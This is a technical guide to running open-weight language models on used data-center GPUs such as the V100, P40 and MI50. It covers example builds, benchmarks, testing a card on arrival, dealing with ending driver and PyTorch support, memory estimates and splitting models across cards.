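The YouTuber Hardware Haven put a 16 GB module and its adapter in a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen processor and cooled the module with an 80 mm fan and a 3D-printed duct. The card generated 130 tokens a second running OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20b in Ollama, a program that downloads and runs open-weight models. The Radeon RX 7800 XT in the YouTuber's everyday computer, a gaming card with the same amount of memory, generated about 90.

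Hardware Haven also ran the comparison with the RTX 3060 described earlier, first at factory settings and then with both cards limited to 100 watts. These are the results that Tom's Hardware reports, with the efficiency worked out from them:

| | V100, factory settings | RTX 3060, factory settings | V100, 100 W limit | RTX 3060, 100 W limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 108 | 76 | 95 | 68 |
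| Power (W) | 293 | 235 | 170 | 171 |
| Tokens per joule | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The power figures must include the rest of the computer, since a card limited to 100 watts couldn't draw 170 alone. Cutting the V100's limit from 300 watts to 100 slowed it by only 12%, which fits the earlier point that generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Prompt processing would probably slow down more, so a limit of 150 watts may suit someone who works with long documents.

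The V100 is less efficient under light loads. Idle power use was 45 watts with the V100 and 35 with the RTX 3060. Hardware Haven also tested the V100 with Frigate, a program that recognizes people and animals in security-camera footage. It detected a dog immediately, which the small Intel computer used before had struggled to do. But the V100 drew over 100 watts for two cameras, while the Intel computer had used 26 watts for six.

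### A V100 beside a gaming card

The £200 build is the gaming PC described earlier, in which a V100 module and an RTX 4080 share one model. The V100's adapter came with a heatsink and a fan, and most of the work went into the fan because no software on Linux or Windows could slow it down. The owner guessed that its four-pin plug was wired like an ordinary case fan's, and touched two of the wires to a 9-volt battery. The fan turned, much more quietly than on its usual 12 volts. A £2 cable from the adapter's plug to a spare fan connector on the motherboard then gave full control of the fan's speed. At 10% fan speed, the card stays under 50°C at full load. The card has never drawn more than about 150 watts, probably in part because the two GPUs take turns on each token.

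The owner installed Linux on an external drive. The computer starts as an AI server with both GPUs when the drive is plugged in, and otherwise starts Windows for games. After a restart, the V100 sometimes disappears from the list of devices, and llama.cpp then keeps failing because the model doesn't fit on the other card. Switching the power off completely for a few seconds always brings the V100 back. This hardly matters at home, but a small firm with an unattended server would need someone who can reach the switch.

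### Four V100s on a Lenovo mini PC

Downing's *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s to a Lenovo* (2026) describes the largest of the three builds, which uses a ThinkCentre M720q Tiny, an office computer about the size of a thick book. The cards, with printed fan ducts on their ends, sit in docks outside the computer. They connect through OCuLink, a type of cable that carries PCIe out of the case, usually with four lanes instead of the sixteen in a full slot.

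Lenovo's firmware could support only two of the four 32 GB cards. The builder replaced it with coreboot, free firmware that owners can modify, and all four then worked. Since the hardware hardly changed, the problem must have been how much address space Lenovo's firmware set aside. The build also needed a solder bridge, a drop of solder that joins two contacts, probably to make the processor split its one PCIe slot into several links. This is a known modification on small Intel computers.

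Installing new firmware can leave a computer unable to start, so this isn't a good first project. A different mini PC may not need new firmware. *The Frankenstein MiniPC* describes an AOOSTAR computer with one P40 attached over OCuLink and a second over USB4, both of which worked immediately. With a third P40 and a 48 GB workstation card, the machine has 120 GB of VRAM. It cost about €3,200 and draws around 60 watts when idle.

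Downing's headline gives a speed of 285 tokens a second with Qwen3.8-27B, but not how many requests ran at once. If the model is dense, like earlier Qwen models of this size, and its weights are stored in four bits, one V100 can generate at most 59 tokens a second for a single answer, as calculated earlier. When each of the four cards holds some of the layers, the cards take turns, so this limit stays the same. Software that splits every layer across all four cards could raise it to 237 tokens a second.

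Generating one answer at 285 tokens a second would therefore require both that finer division and multi-token prediction. If prediction doubled the number of tokens produced per reading, the machine would have to reach about 60% of the ceiling. Good single cards do that, but these cards would also have to exchange results twice per layer over narrow cables.

The machine can reach 285 tokens a second much more easily by serving many requests at once, because the GPU can read the parameters once and use them to write a token for every open request. With eight requests, each user would get about 36 tokens a second. The figure is therefore most likely a total across requests, and one person using the machine alone should expect a few dozen tokens a second.

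### Testing a card on arrival

A buyer should test a used card within the seller's return period. The commands here are for Nvidia cards, and AMD's `rocm-smi` does some of the same jobs.

1. **Memory size.** `nvidia-smi` should list the card with the memory the seller advertised. A P40 may show about 23,000 MiB instead of 24,576, because its error correction uses some of the memory. If the card is missing, the buyer should check the power plug, Above 4G Decoding and the seating of the module, then switch the computer fully off and on.
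2. **Error counts.** `nvidia-smi -q -d ECC` lists memory errors, both since the last restart and over the card's whole life. A few old errors that the card corrected are tolerable. Uncorrected errors that appear during testing are a good reason to send it back.
3. **Temperature under load.** A stress program such as gpu-burn keeps the card busy and checks its arithmetic at the same time. It should run for at least 20 minutes, since the P40 without a fan took ten to overheat. A steady temperature well below 80°C is fine. A card that drops out as soon as the load starts probably has a power problem, while one that fails after several minutes is more likely too hot.
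4. **A known benchmark.** On a 16 GB V100, gpt-oss-20b should write roughly 118 to 130 tokens a second, going by llama.cpp users' results and Hardware Haven's. With a 2,048-token prompt, it should read about 3,500. Lon.TV measured 1,100 and just over 90 with other mixture-of-experts models on a 32 GB card, so the model has to be the same for the comparison to mean anything. For a P40, the old builder's result of 9 tokens a second with a 33-billion-parameter model is a reasonable minimum.

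If the card generates text at the expected speed but processes prompts several times too slowly, the problem is more likely to be in the software than in the hardware, and trying another version of llama.cpp is easier than returning the card.

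## Keeping the software working after makers end support

A card that passes these tests may run for years, but new versions of the software it needs are starting to drop support for it. Nvidia will fix security flaws in its last driver for the P40, P100 and V100 until June 2028. PyTorch, which much AI software is built on, stopped offering ready-made versions for those cards in October 2026. AMD began winding down its software support for the MI50 and MI60 in 2023. The cards still work after support ends, but owners have to choose software versions carefully and eventually stop updating some of the software.

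### Four layers of software

The driver is the part of the operating system that controls the card. The next layer up is a toolkit, CUDA for Nvidia cards and ROCm for AMD's. It contains a compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the GPU, and libraries of common operations such as matrix multiplication. Many AI programs also need PyTorch, which most researchers use to write and train their models. The top layer is the program that runs the model, such as llama.cpp or vLLM, a server built to handle many users at once. llama.cpp uses the toolkit directly and doesn't need PyTorch, which matters a great deal for old cards.

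"Support" means something different at each layer. A driver supports a card if it can operate the card and the maker still fixes security flaws. A toolkit supports a card if its compiler can produce code for it. Each GPU generation has its own machine code, which Nvidia identifies by a "compute capability" number. The P100 is 6.0 and the P40 is 6.1 (both Pascal), and the V100 is 7.0 (Volta). A prebuilt copy of PyTorch contains operations compiled separately for each generation its developers chose to include. If the card's generation is missing, PyTorch usually installs normally and then stops with an error such as "no kernel image is available" (a kernel here is a small GPU program).

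### Nvidia's cut-off

CUDA 13's compiler can't build programs for any of the three Nvidia cards. It only supports GPUs with compute capability 7.5 or higher, according to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*. Programs built with CUDA 12.9 or earlier still run on any card that the driver supports. Driver branch 580 is the last to support these three, and NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists June 2028 as the end of support for its data-center version. Support for an older long-term branch, 535, ended in June 2026, so anyone still using it needs to move to 580 to have a supported driver.

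A routine system update that installs driver branch 595 leaves the computer without a working driver for its V100. The monitoring program `nvidia-smi` can mislead users because it reports a CUDA 13 version under branch 580. The driver can run CUDA 13 programs on newer cards, but a V100 still needs programs built with CUDA 12.

PyTorch's developers publish several builds of each release, one for each CUDA version. They follow Nvidia's policy on dropping old cards, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *GPU support and obsolescence*. But they began dropping cards before CUDA 13 forced them to. Release 2.8 dropped Pascal from the CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 builds, partly to limit the download size, as PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update* announced.

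A GPU can lose support in PyTorch because a library that PyTorch depends on has dropped it. PyTorch's CUDA 12.8 build supported the V100 until release 2.11. By then Nvidia had removed Volta, the V100's architecture, from new versions of cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations. PyTorch's developers could either keep the V100 or update cuDNN, and they chose to update, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*.

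The CUDA 12.6 build still covered both generations, but owners now had to request it explicitly. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* warned that the plain command `pip install torch` would fetch a CUDA 13.0 build from then on. PyTorch kept offering the CUDA 12.6 build with new releases until the autumn. Its *Notice* (2026) made 2.14 the last release to include it, and PyTorch (2026) released version 2.15 on 28 October with CUDA 13.2 as the default.

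| PyTorch release | Ready-made builds for the P40 and P100 | Ready-made builds for the V100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 2.10 | CUDA 12.6 | CUDA 12.6 and 12.8 |
| 2.11 to 2.14 | CUDA 12.6 | CUDA 12.6 |
| 2.15 | None | None |

People who combine an old card with a new one have fewer PyTorch builds to choose from. The CUDA 12.6 builds have no code for Blackwell, the generation of the RTX 5060 Ti, so a machine with that card and a V100 can't use both from one copy of PyTorch 2.14. The CUDA 12.8 build of PyTorch 2.10 appears to be the last that supports both cards.

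Owners can still compile PyTorch 2.15 themselves with the CUDA 12.6 toolkit. They set the variable `TORCH_CUDA_ARCH_LIST` to 7.0 for a V100 or 6.1 for a P40. Compiling often takes hours on an ordinary computer. PyTorch's developers have kept one automatic CUDA 12.6 build so that they notice when a change breaks compilation. That build checks only compilation, so a version could pass and still fail on a real V100. The developers particularly asked to hear from V100 users because the V100's generation is the most widely deployed of those they were dropping.

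### vLLM and FlashAttention on the V100

In 2025, vLLM's installation guide still listed compute capability 7.0 as the minimum, which supported the V100 but excluded the P40 and P100. Support for the V100 has since become less secure. In September 2026, engineers from IBM, Meta and Hugging Face wrote in PyTorch's *Hardware-Agnostic Models in vLLM* that vLLM was changing internally to get the most out of the newest hardware. These changes no longer work with PyTorch's automatic compiler when it tries to compile a whole model at once, and the engineers warned that owners of older GPUs might be affected.

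Their remedy is a second set of model components meant to work on any hardware. PyTorchKR's *vLLM의 하드웨어에 구애받지 않는 모델* (2026), the Korean version of the post, reports that on an H100 these came within 3.4% of the speed of the specialized ones, averaged over three recent models. This is encouraging for portability, but V100 owners can't infer much from a result on an H100.

vLLM's dependence on PyTorch is the more immediate problem. AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) pairs vLLM 0.32 with PyTorch 2.14. If the Nvidia version has the same requirement, current vLLM still uses the last PyTorch release with ready-made V100 code, and owners would have to compile both programs when vLLM moves to a newer release. Even now, keeping PyTorch at 2.14 may not be enough, because vLLM's own download also contains GPU code that must support Volta.

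FlashAttention is a faster way of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. The official package has required an Ampere card or newer since its second version, so it doesn't run on a V100. Programs that require FlashAttention won't start on that card, but others switch to slower code. llama.cpp has its own attention code that runs on Pascal and Volta, which is one more reason most owners of these cards use it.

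### What AMD still offers

AMD ended support much sooner. gfx906, the chip in the MI50 and MI60, entered "end of maintenance" with ROCm 5.7 in the third quarter of 2023. The chip was barely five years old, and AMD's partners were still selling cards with it, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD "Vega" Architecture Gets No More ROCm Updates After Release 5.6* (2023). In ROCm 10.2.0, the oldest server card on AMD's support list is the MI100, the MI50's successor.

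AMD's *System requirements (Linux)* (2026) marks the MI50 as unsupported and explains that programs may still run, but AMD's ready-made libraries will cause errors. This is milder than Nvidia's cut in one important way. CUDA 13 can't compile code for a V100 at all, whereas volunteers at the *GFX906 Wiki* were still compiling and running new code on four gfx906 cards in February 2026. MI50 owners mainly lack the libraries, which other people can build.

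AMD has made that easier, though perhaps without the MI50 in mind. Since version 7.14, it has built ROCm with an open system called TheRock, according to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026). TheRock also produces automatic nightly builds of unfinished work, and in June 2026 AMD's *ROCm SDK nightly tarballs* included a gfx906 category. AMD calls such cards "community-enabled" and leaves them out of its official releases. An MI50 owner can therefore try a recent version of ROCm that AMD compiled, but AMD doesn't promise that it works or that anyone will fix it.

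### What volunteers supply

Most MI50 owners are better off with containers, which package a program with every library it needs. *ML-gfx906* (mixa3607, 2025) provides a set of them for the MI50's chip, gfx906. By April 2026 the set included ROCm 7.2.1, PyTorch 2.11, vLLM 0.19.1, llama.cpp and the image generator ComfyUI. It also includes tuned matrix-multiplication files, the kind of library code AMD has stopped shipping. PyTorch 2.11 was the latest release at the time, so MI50 owners had software about as current as that available for supported AMD cards.

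Anyone building vLLM from source for an MI50 has had to change two files in Triton, the compiler that vLLM uses for much of its GPU code. *vLLM for gfx906*, a modified copy (or fork) by the programmer nalanzeyu, comes with containers and saves owners that work. The host computer needs only AMD's driver from ROCm 6.3, because the container includes everything else. The programmer calls the fork "just a passion project shared for fun", doesn't plan to put much effort into it and asks people not to base purchases on it. Buyers should take that seriously, especially if they need vLLM every working day, because they would be depending on a volunteer's spare time.

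Volunteers also rewrite the kernels to make them faster. The chip's 4-bit instruction multiplies eight pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. The *GFX906 Wiki* measured about 44 trillion operations a second when each instruction had to wait for the previous total, and the 86 trillion given earlier when each thread kept four separate totals. It also found that passing values directly between neighboring threads was about twice as fast as using the chip's shared memory. A general-purpose program won't necessarily use either technique.

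iacopPBK, in *llama.cpp-gfx906*, applies this kind of tuning to llama.cpp, including a new kernel for multiplying 4-bit parameters, the operation that takes up most of generation. The weakness of such a fork is its age. It starts from llama.cpp build 7676, while mixa3607's containers had already reached build 8799 by April. Each new family of models usually needs new code in llama.cpp, so a fork can be the fastest way to run last year's models and unable to open this year's. It makes sense to keep the ordinary version alongside it.

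### Freezing a working machine

The aim is to freeze the lower software layers while continuing to update llama.cpp, which changes fastest and has the fewest dependencies. The best time to freeze them is while everything works.

1. **Hold the driver.** On Ubuntu, `apt-mark hold` followed by the name of the driver package stops updates from replacing branch 580. It has to be Nvidia's proprietary version, because the driver with open kernel modules doesn't work with cards older than Turing, the generation after Volta.
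2. **Pin PyTorch.** The command is `pip3 install torch==2.14.0 torchvision==0.29.0`, with the `--index-url` option pointing to PyTorch's CUDA 12.6 downloads. Afterwards, `torch.cuda.get_arch_list()` should include `sm_70` for a V100 or `sm_60` for a P100 or P40. `pip freeze` records the exact version of every other package.
3. **Choose one toolkit.** Nvidia recommends CUDA 12.9 for old cards, and it is fine for compiling llama.cpp. Anyone compiling PyTorch should use 12.6, which its developers still check, with a version of cuDNN that includes Volta.
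4. **Put each program in its own container.** The driver stays on the host, and an experiment with a new vLLM can't damage a working installation. Nvidia cards also need a small add-on that gives containers access to the GPU.
5. **Keep the installers.** Download pages and volunteers' accounts can disappear. `docker save` writes a container to a file and `pip download` fetches Python packages without installing them. The driver, the toolkit, the llama.cpp source code and an installation image of the operating system belong on the same backup disk.
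6. **Rebuild once from the backup.** Installing everything on a spare disk with the network cable unplugged soon shows which file is missing.

A lab or firm needs a written record of these versions nearly as much as it needs the files. Without one, it may be unable to repair the machine after the person who built it leaves.

Software kept at an old version also keeps its security flaws. A GPU driver runs with the highest privileges, so a flaw in it can let an ordinary program take control of the whole machine. An attacker normally has to be running code on the machine already, so the risk is small for one person using llama.cpp at home and much greater on a university server where dozens of students run their own programs. Containers give only limited protection because they all use the host's driver.

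PyTorch carries a different risk because its traditional model files can contain program code. Version 2.6 fixed a flaw that let a malicious file run code even in the loading mode meant to prevent it. A machine that stays on 2.14 won't get fixes for similar flaws found later. Model files in the safetensors format or llama.cpp's GGUF format hold data and no Python code, so they are safer, though the programs that read them can still have flaws.

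Once driver fixes stop in 2028, the machine should accept connections only from known computers on the local network and have no direct access to the internet. Another, fully updated computer can download the models and handle logins. After that date, such a card is poorly suited to a server shared with untrusted users, and a firm that bought one to protect confidential files should probably retire it or limit it to one trusted program.

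### Which layer is likely to fail first

PyTorch was the first to drop support for old Nvidia cards, at least in its prebuilt releases. Anyone who trains models or uses new research code will notice soon, as programs begin to require PyTorch 2.15 or later. Someone who only runs models in llama.cpp may not notice at all. In its 2025 *Local LLM on a Budget*, Hardware Corner expected llama.cpp to keep offering builds for older CUDA versions for some time. Old cards can also still run new models. In November 2026, Downing described a machine with three V100s running Qwen 3.6, released that year, at about 100 tokens a second.

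The driver will probably be the first serious obstacle for these owners, some time after June 2028. Anyone can compile PyTorch, but most of Nvidia's driver for these cards is closed, so only Nvidia can fix it. New versions of Linux also change the internal interfaces that drivers rely on. Volunteers have patched the open outer part of older Nvidia drivers to keep up, and owners can delay the problem by staying on a long-supported release such as Ubuntu 24.04, which gets standard security updates until 2029. A V100 that runs llama.cpp should therefore stay usable until at least mid-2028, and probably into 2029, unless the card breaks.

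The MI50 and MI60 lose support in the reverse order. Support ended first in the ready-made libraries, and the driver may well last longest because it is open source and part of Linux. The cards' main weakness is that they depend on a handful of people to build the libraries and containers.

### A 2011 card running a 2026 model

In *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6 GB 2011 GPU*, Opus and Lu (2026) tested an extreme case of using a card after support has ended. They used a Tesla C2075, a server card with 6 GB of memory, no tensor cores and no fast 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. CUDA 8.0 was the last toolkit that could compile for it, so they ran that version in a container and wrote the whole inference program by hand.

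Their model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about three billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. They removed half of its experts, the blocks from which the model picks a few per token, and stored the rest at four bits per weight. The reduced model still took 10.5 GB, nearly twice the card's memory, so the remaining experts had to stay in the computer's ordinary memory.

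This forced them to divide the work between the card and the computer's processors. During prompt processing, the computer sent one layer's experts to the card at a time, and the card applied them to all the input tokens together. The transfer was worthwhile because hundreds of tokens shared it. Generation handles only one token at a time, so sending parameters across the slot would have taken longer than computing with them on the processors. The computer's two six-core Xeons, about as old as the card, therefore did all of the generation.

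After tuning, the card processed a 947-token prompt in 37.5 seconds (about 25 tokens a second), down from 57.2 seconds. The processors generated 8.6 tokens a second, up from 2.8, mainly because Opus and Lu rewrote the calculation to use 8-bit integers. A 60-token answer took 45 seconds in total, most of it on the card, but for a 1,000-token answer the processors' share would take nearly two minutes, about three quarters of the total. Saving the model's internal state helped most when a prompt was repeated, cutting the processing time for 1,871 tokens from 78 seconds to half a second.

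The card sat idle during generation, so Opus and Lu gave it the last step, choosing the next token from the model's vocabulary. This increased the time per token from 116 to 139 milliseconds. Three attempts to rewrite the card's own kernels brought no improvement either. The evidence on answer quality is thin, mostly a small exam-grading task on which the reduced model matched the reference score.

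Two people still got software working on the C2075 years after it lost toolkit support. But its small memory and slow connection kept it from helping with generation, even with software written specially for it. A card stops being useful when it adds too little to the processor beside it to justify the electricity and effort. The P40 and V100 are a long way from that point, because they can hold a good model entirely in their own memory and read it much faster than an ordinary computer reads from its main memory. The effort may also shrink, since AI coding tools can now do much of the work of writing kernels for unsupported hardware.

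## Running open-weight models on one card or several

The memory needed to run a model depends on both the model and the length of the text, and is worth working out before downloading 20 GB or more.

### Working out whether a model fits

The memory needed, in gigabytes, is

$$M = \frac{N \cdot b}{8} + \frac{T \cdot k}{10^9} + w$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions, *b* is the average number of bits per parameter, *T* is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer together, *k* is the bytes of key-value cache per token, and *w* is the program's working memory.

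The most common four-bit format in llama.cpp, Q4_K_M, averages 4.89 bits per parameter because it adds scaling factors and keeps some parameters at higher precision. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* uses that average to estimate 110 GB for a model with 180 billion parameters and 16.5 GB for a dense model with 27 billion. The actual file size is more reliable where the download page shows it. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* gives 22.13 GB for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B in this format, slightly more than the 21.4 GB estimated from the average.

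The cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer with ordinary attention. Recent Qwen models have few such layers. Qwen 3.6 27B has 16, with 1,024 numbers in each list. At 16 bits per number, each token takes 2 lists × 16 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes. The 35B model has ten such layers and 512 numbers per list, so each token takes 20,480 bytes. Older designs need far more. Llama 3.3 70B takes 327,680 bytes per token, so a 32,768-token context fills 10.7 GB. Storing the cache at eight bits per number roughly halves these figures.

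Working memory is small by comparison. InsiderLLM's RTX 3090 used at most 22.8 GB for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B with 8,192 tokens, about half a gigabyte more than the parameters and cache. One gigabyte per card is a safe allowance. Units also matter when space is tight. Card memory is measured in gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes, while download pages usually use 10⁹, so a "24 GB" card holds 25.8 GB in the download page's units.

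This table shows the formula's results for both models, assuming the newer Qwen 3.8 27B has the same layout as version 3.6. The token counts are the longest context that fits with a 16-bit cache, and 262,144 tokens is the models' own limit.

| VRAM | Dense 27B model | 35B mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | Too big at four bits. At 3.5 bits, 67,000 tokens | Too big at four bits. At 3 bits, about 150,000 tokens |
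| 24 GB | Four bits, 126,000 tokens | Four bits, 129,000 tokens |
| 32 GB | Four bits, 257,000 tokens, or eight bits, 71,000 | Four bits, full context |
| 64 GB (two cards) | Eight bits, full context, or 16 bits, 194,000 tokens | Eight bits, full context. Too big at 16 bits |

A P40 with error correction switched on has less usable memory, which cuts the 24 GB figures to about 100,000 and 48,000 tokens.

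A model's name can understate its parameter count. Alibaba released Qwen 4 35B-A3B on 3 December 2026, and its four-bit download is 35 GB. A third of that is a lookup table of word pairs and triples, whose 20 billion parameters aren't counted in the name. The table doesn't need to be in VRAM. On InsiderLLM's RTX 3090, the rest of the model took 22.3 of the card's 24 GB and generated 127 tokens a second with the table in ordinary memory, or 124 with it on a solid-state drive. Forcing the table onto the GPU, using a smaller version of the model to leave room for it, cut the speed to 2.25 tokens a second.

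If a mixture-of-experts model is slightly too big for the card, llama.cpp can keep some of its experts in system memory. InsiderLLM ran Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B this way at 39 tokens a second on a 12 GB RTX 3060, with the experts of 24 layers off the card. The slowdown is greater for long prompts. Moving all of Qwen 4's experts off the RTX 3090 cut generation to a third of its normal speed and prompt processing to less than a seventh. An old Xeon with slow memory would probably do worse.

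### Mixture-of-experts models on old cards

For each token, the GPU reads all 16.5 GB of the dense 27B model but only about 1.9 GB of the 35B mixture-of-experts model, so the larger model should be much faster. It also needs only about a ninth as much arithmetic as the dense one. This makes it a good fit for a retired card, which has a lot of memory for its price but not much arithmetic speed.

The gain is smaller in practice, only about threefold on wtarreau's MI50, because each GPU program takes a fixed time to start. This overhead has grown as models have become more complicated. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026) reports that one layer needed 13 separate GPU programs in OpenAI's GPT-2 and 17 in GPT-3. OpenAI's later mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss, needed 21, partly because it also has to choose experts and sort tokens among them.

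Quantization still helps. On a pair of MI50s, a 30-billion-parameter model with three billion active parameters ran at 31 tokens a second in 16-bit form, while wtarreau got 76 from the same kind of model at about five bits. But below four bits, both speed and accuracy can drop. The 235-billion-parameter model that wtarreau fit into two cards uses 22 billion parameters per token, or about 5 GB at that level of compression, so its ceiling is about 200 tokens a second, but it reached only 20. The dense 32-billion-parameter model reached 45% of its ceiling on the same hardware, so with the larger model the cards probably spent much of their time unpacking the compressed numbers.

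A mixture-of-experts model usually gives weaker answers than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Someone with a 32 GB V100 who can wait a little longer for answers may well prefer the dense 27B model to the 35B mixture-of-experts model, even though the latter is larger and faster.

### Why long prompts take so long

The time for a complete answer is

$$t = \frac{n_{\text{in}}}{p} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{g}$$

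where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer, *p* is the prompt-processing speed and *g* is the generation speed. With long documents, the first part takes over.

llocalhost's *All Benchmark Results* has a good example, a machine with three MI50s running a four-bit version of GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with about 106 billion parameters. The total times fit prompts of roughly 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and answers of 500, which gives these waits:

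| Prompt (tokens) | Prompt speed (tokens/s) | Wait before the answer | Generation speed (tokens/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 318 | 3 s | 25.8 | 23 s |
| 4,000 | 291 | 14 s | 20.4 | 39 s |
| 8,000 | 286 | 28 s | 18.1 | 56 s |
| 16,000 | 306 | 52 s | 18.4 | 80 s |
| 32,000 | 230 | 2 min 19 s | 13.9 | 2 min 56 s |
| 64,000 | 130 | 8 min 12 s | 9.2 | 9 min 7 s |

At 1,000 tokens, this is a pleasant machine to chat with. At 64,000, its owner can make coffee while it reads.

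Attention makes both speeds fall as the context gets longer. Dürrmeier and Lerner point out that it is the only part of generation that takes more work as the context grows. They also found, on three newer generations of Nvidia card, that attention code leaves much of the GPU idle, so better software might recover some of the lost speed. They didn't test a V100 or an AMD card.

Mixture-of-experts models speed up prompt processing less than their low arithmetic suggests. With a 512-token prompt, wtarreau's MI50 processed 588 tokens a second with the mixture-of-experts model and 278 with the dense one. That is only about twice as fast, even though the mixture-of-experts model needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. The model spreads the prompt's tokens across many experts, so each expert handles only a few, and GPUs are inefficient at such small matrix multiplications.

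The easiest remedy is to process each document only once. llama.cpp's server keeps the cache from the previous request, so the answer to a second question about the same report starts almost immediately if the report comes first in the prompt and hasn't changed. This helps less with a coding agent that keeps opening new files.

### Dividing a model between cards

When a model needs more than one card, the simplest method is to give each card some of the layers. The first card computes its layers and passes the result to the second, which continues from there. llama.cpp does this by default, and its `--tensor-split` option sets each card's share, so the cards don't have to match.

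Splitting a model across cards by layer requires very little traffic between them. A typical 27B model has 64 layers and passes 5,120 numbers from each layer to the next, about 10 KB per token at 16 bits. This data crosses the link only when the next layer is on another card. A 10,000-token prompt therefore sends about 0.1 GB between two cards, which a single PCIe lane can carry in about a tenth of a second.

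But a single answer gets no faster, because the cards process each token one after the other. wtarreau found that a second MI50 made no difference in llama.cpp's standard benchmark but nearly doubled the processing speed for long prompts. llama.cpp cuts a long prompt into chunks, so the first card can start on the next chunk while the second finishes the previous one. Two people using the machine at once can also keep both cards busy.

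The alternative, tensor parallelism, splits every layer, so each card holds a slice of each matrix. The cards compute at the same time and then add up their partial results. For one token of the dense model, two V100s would each read half of the 16.5 GB, which would cut the minimum reading time from 18 milliseconds to 9.

The cards have to exchange results about twice per layer, or 128 times per token for the dense model. Each exchange is small but has a start-up delay. If the delay is 20 microseconds, a plausible figure over PCIe, the exchanges add 2.6 milliseconds per token, and the dense model is still about 1.5 times faster than on one card. Tensor parallelism would make the 35B mixture-of-experts model slightly slower. Reading its parameters takes only about two milliseconds per token, so splitting them saves about one millisecond, while the 80 exchanges for its 40 layers add 1.6 milliseconds.

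Much more data crosses the link when prompts are long. With a 10,000-token prompt to the dense model, each of two cards sends about 13 GB. That takes a tenth of a second over NVLink, 0.8 seconds over a full PCIe 3.0 slot, more than three seconds over a four-lane OCuLink cable and 13 seconds over a single lane. Two V100s running at half their rated speed would need about four seconds for the arithmetic itself, so the full slot is acceptable, but a single lane would cancel out any gain from the second card.

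Tensor parallelism is the better choice for a large dense model on two or four identical cards with full slots or NVLink. The blogger hullabalooing uses it in vLLM to run a four-bit Llama 3.3 70B on two MI60s, with the context limited to 32,768 tokens. vLLM's `--tensor-parallel-size` option sets the number of cards, which usually has to divide the model's number of attention heads evenly. This often rules out three cards. Splitting the model by layers is better for mismatched cards, narrow cables and most mixture-of-experts models.

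A second card speeds up a small mixture-of-experts model only a little, even over a fast link. RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026) lists two RTX 3090s joined by NVLink at 164 tokens a second on Qwen 4 35B-A3B, while InsiderLLM got 127 from one card. The two tests used different programs and number formats, but the second card didn't double the speed.

### Speculative decoding

Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, measured a 27B model on an RTX 3090 that reads 1,540 tokens a second and writes 44, a 35-fold difference on the same card. Speculative decoding uses some of the arithmetic capacity that sits idle during generation:

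1. A cheap method drafts the next few tokens. It can be a small model from the same family or an extra part trained to work with the main model, as in the multi-token prediction described earlier.
2. The main model processes all the drafted tokens in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt, and so reads its parameters only once.
3. The program keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one the main model would not have chosen. It replaces that one with the main model's choice and starts again.

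Apart from small rounding differences, the main model would have written the same answer alone. When the program samples tokens at random, its acceptance rule leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged.

If the program drafts *n* tokens at a time and keeps a share *a* of them, each round of drafting and checking produces $1 + an$ tokens on average. The speedup is $(1 + an)/c$, where *c* is the time for one round divided by the time for an ordinary pass. AI-RADAR describes a test with eight MI50s running MiniMax M3, a large mixture-of-experts model, in four-bit form. Drafting three tokens at a time raised generation from 11.9 to 19.2 tokens a second, a speedup of 1.6. The acceptance rate was 50%, which would mean 2.5 tokens per round, so each round probably took about 50% longer than an ordinary pass.

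On the RTX 3090, speculative decoding made Qwen 4 35B-A3B 2% to 18% slower. Drafted tokens often need different experts, so the GPU reads more parameters to check them than it would for one token. On the eight MI50s, each pass also includes many slow exchanges between cards, and speculative decoding probably helped there because several tokens share those exchanges. It can help most with a dense model on one card, particularly for program code, which is easy to predict. The drafting part of Qwen 4 also takes 2 GB of VRAM, which is hard to spare on a 24 GB card.

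### How to read a reported speed

llama.cpp's benchmark program labels its standard results pp512 and tg128. As Majid, in *Llama-bench on some consumer-grade AI hardware*, explains, they are the speeds of reading a 512-token prompt and writing 128 tokens. They are useful for comparing cards, but both tests are very short. The `-d` option repeats them with text already in the context. With 8,192 tokens there, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B lost only 4% of its generation speed on InsiderLLM's RTX 3090. GLM-4.5-Air on the three MI50s lost 30% between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. A short test therefore flatters some models much more than others.

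A speed can also be a total over many requests, and the faster model for one user may not have the higher total. In tests of new hardware, eordano measured gpt-oss-120b at 62 tokens a second for one user and a four-bit Qwen3.5-122B at 102. With many requests arriving, gpt-oss reached a total of 2,656 tokens a second and Qwen 1,759.

Some throughput totals count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M2.7 on MI325X* gives 2,916 tokens a second on one modern AMD card when each user gets 30, and 1,111 when each gets 75. The first total works out to 97 users if it counts only output, but about 11 if it also counts input, because the test used prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The speeds may count both, since the prices listed beside them are per million total tokens.

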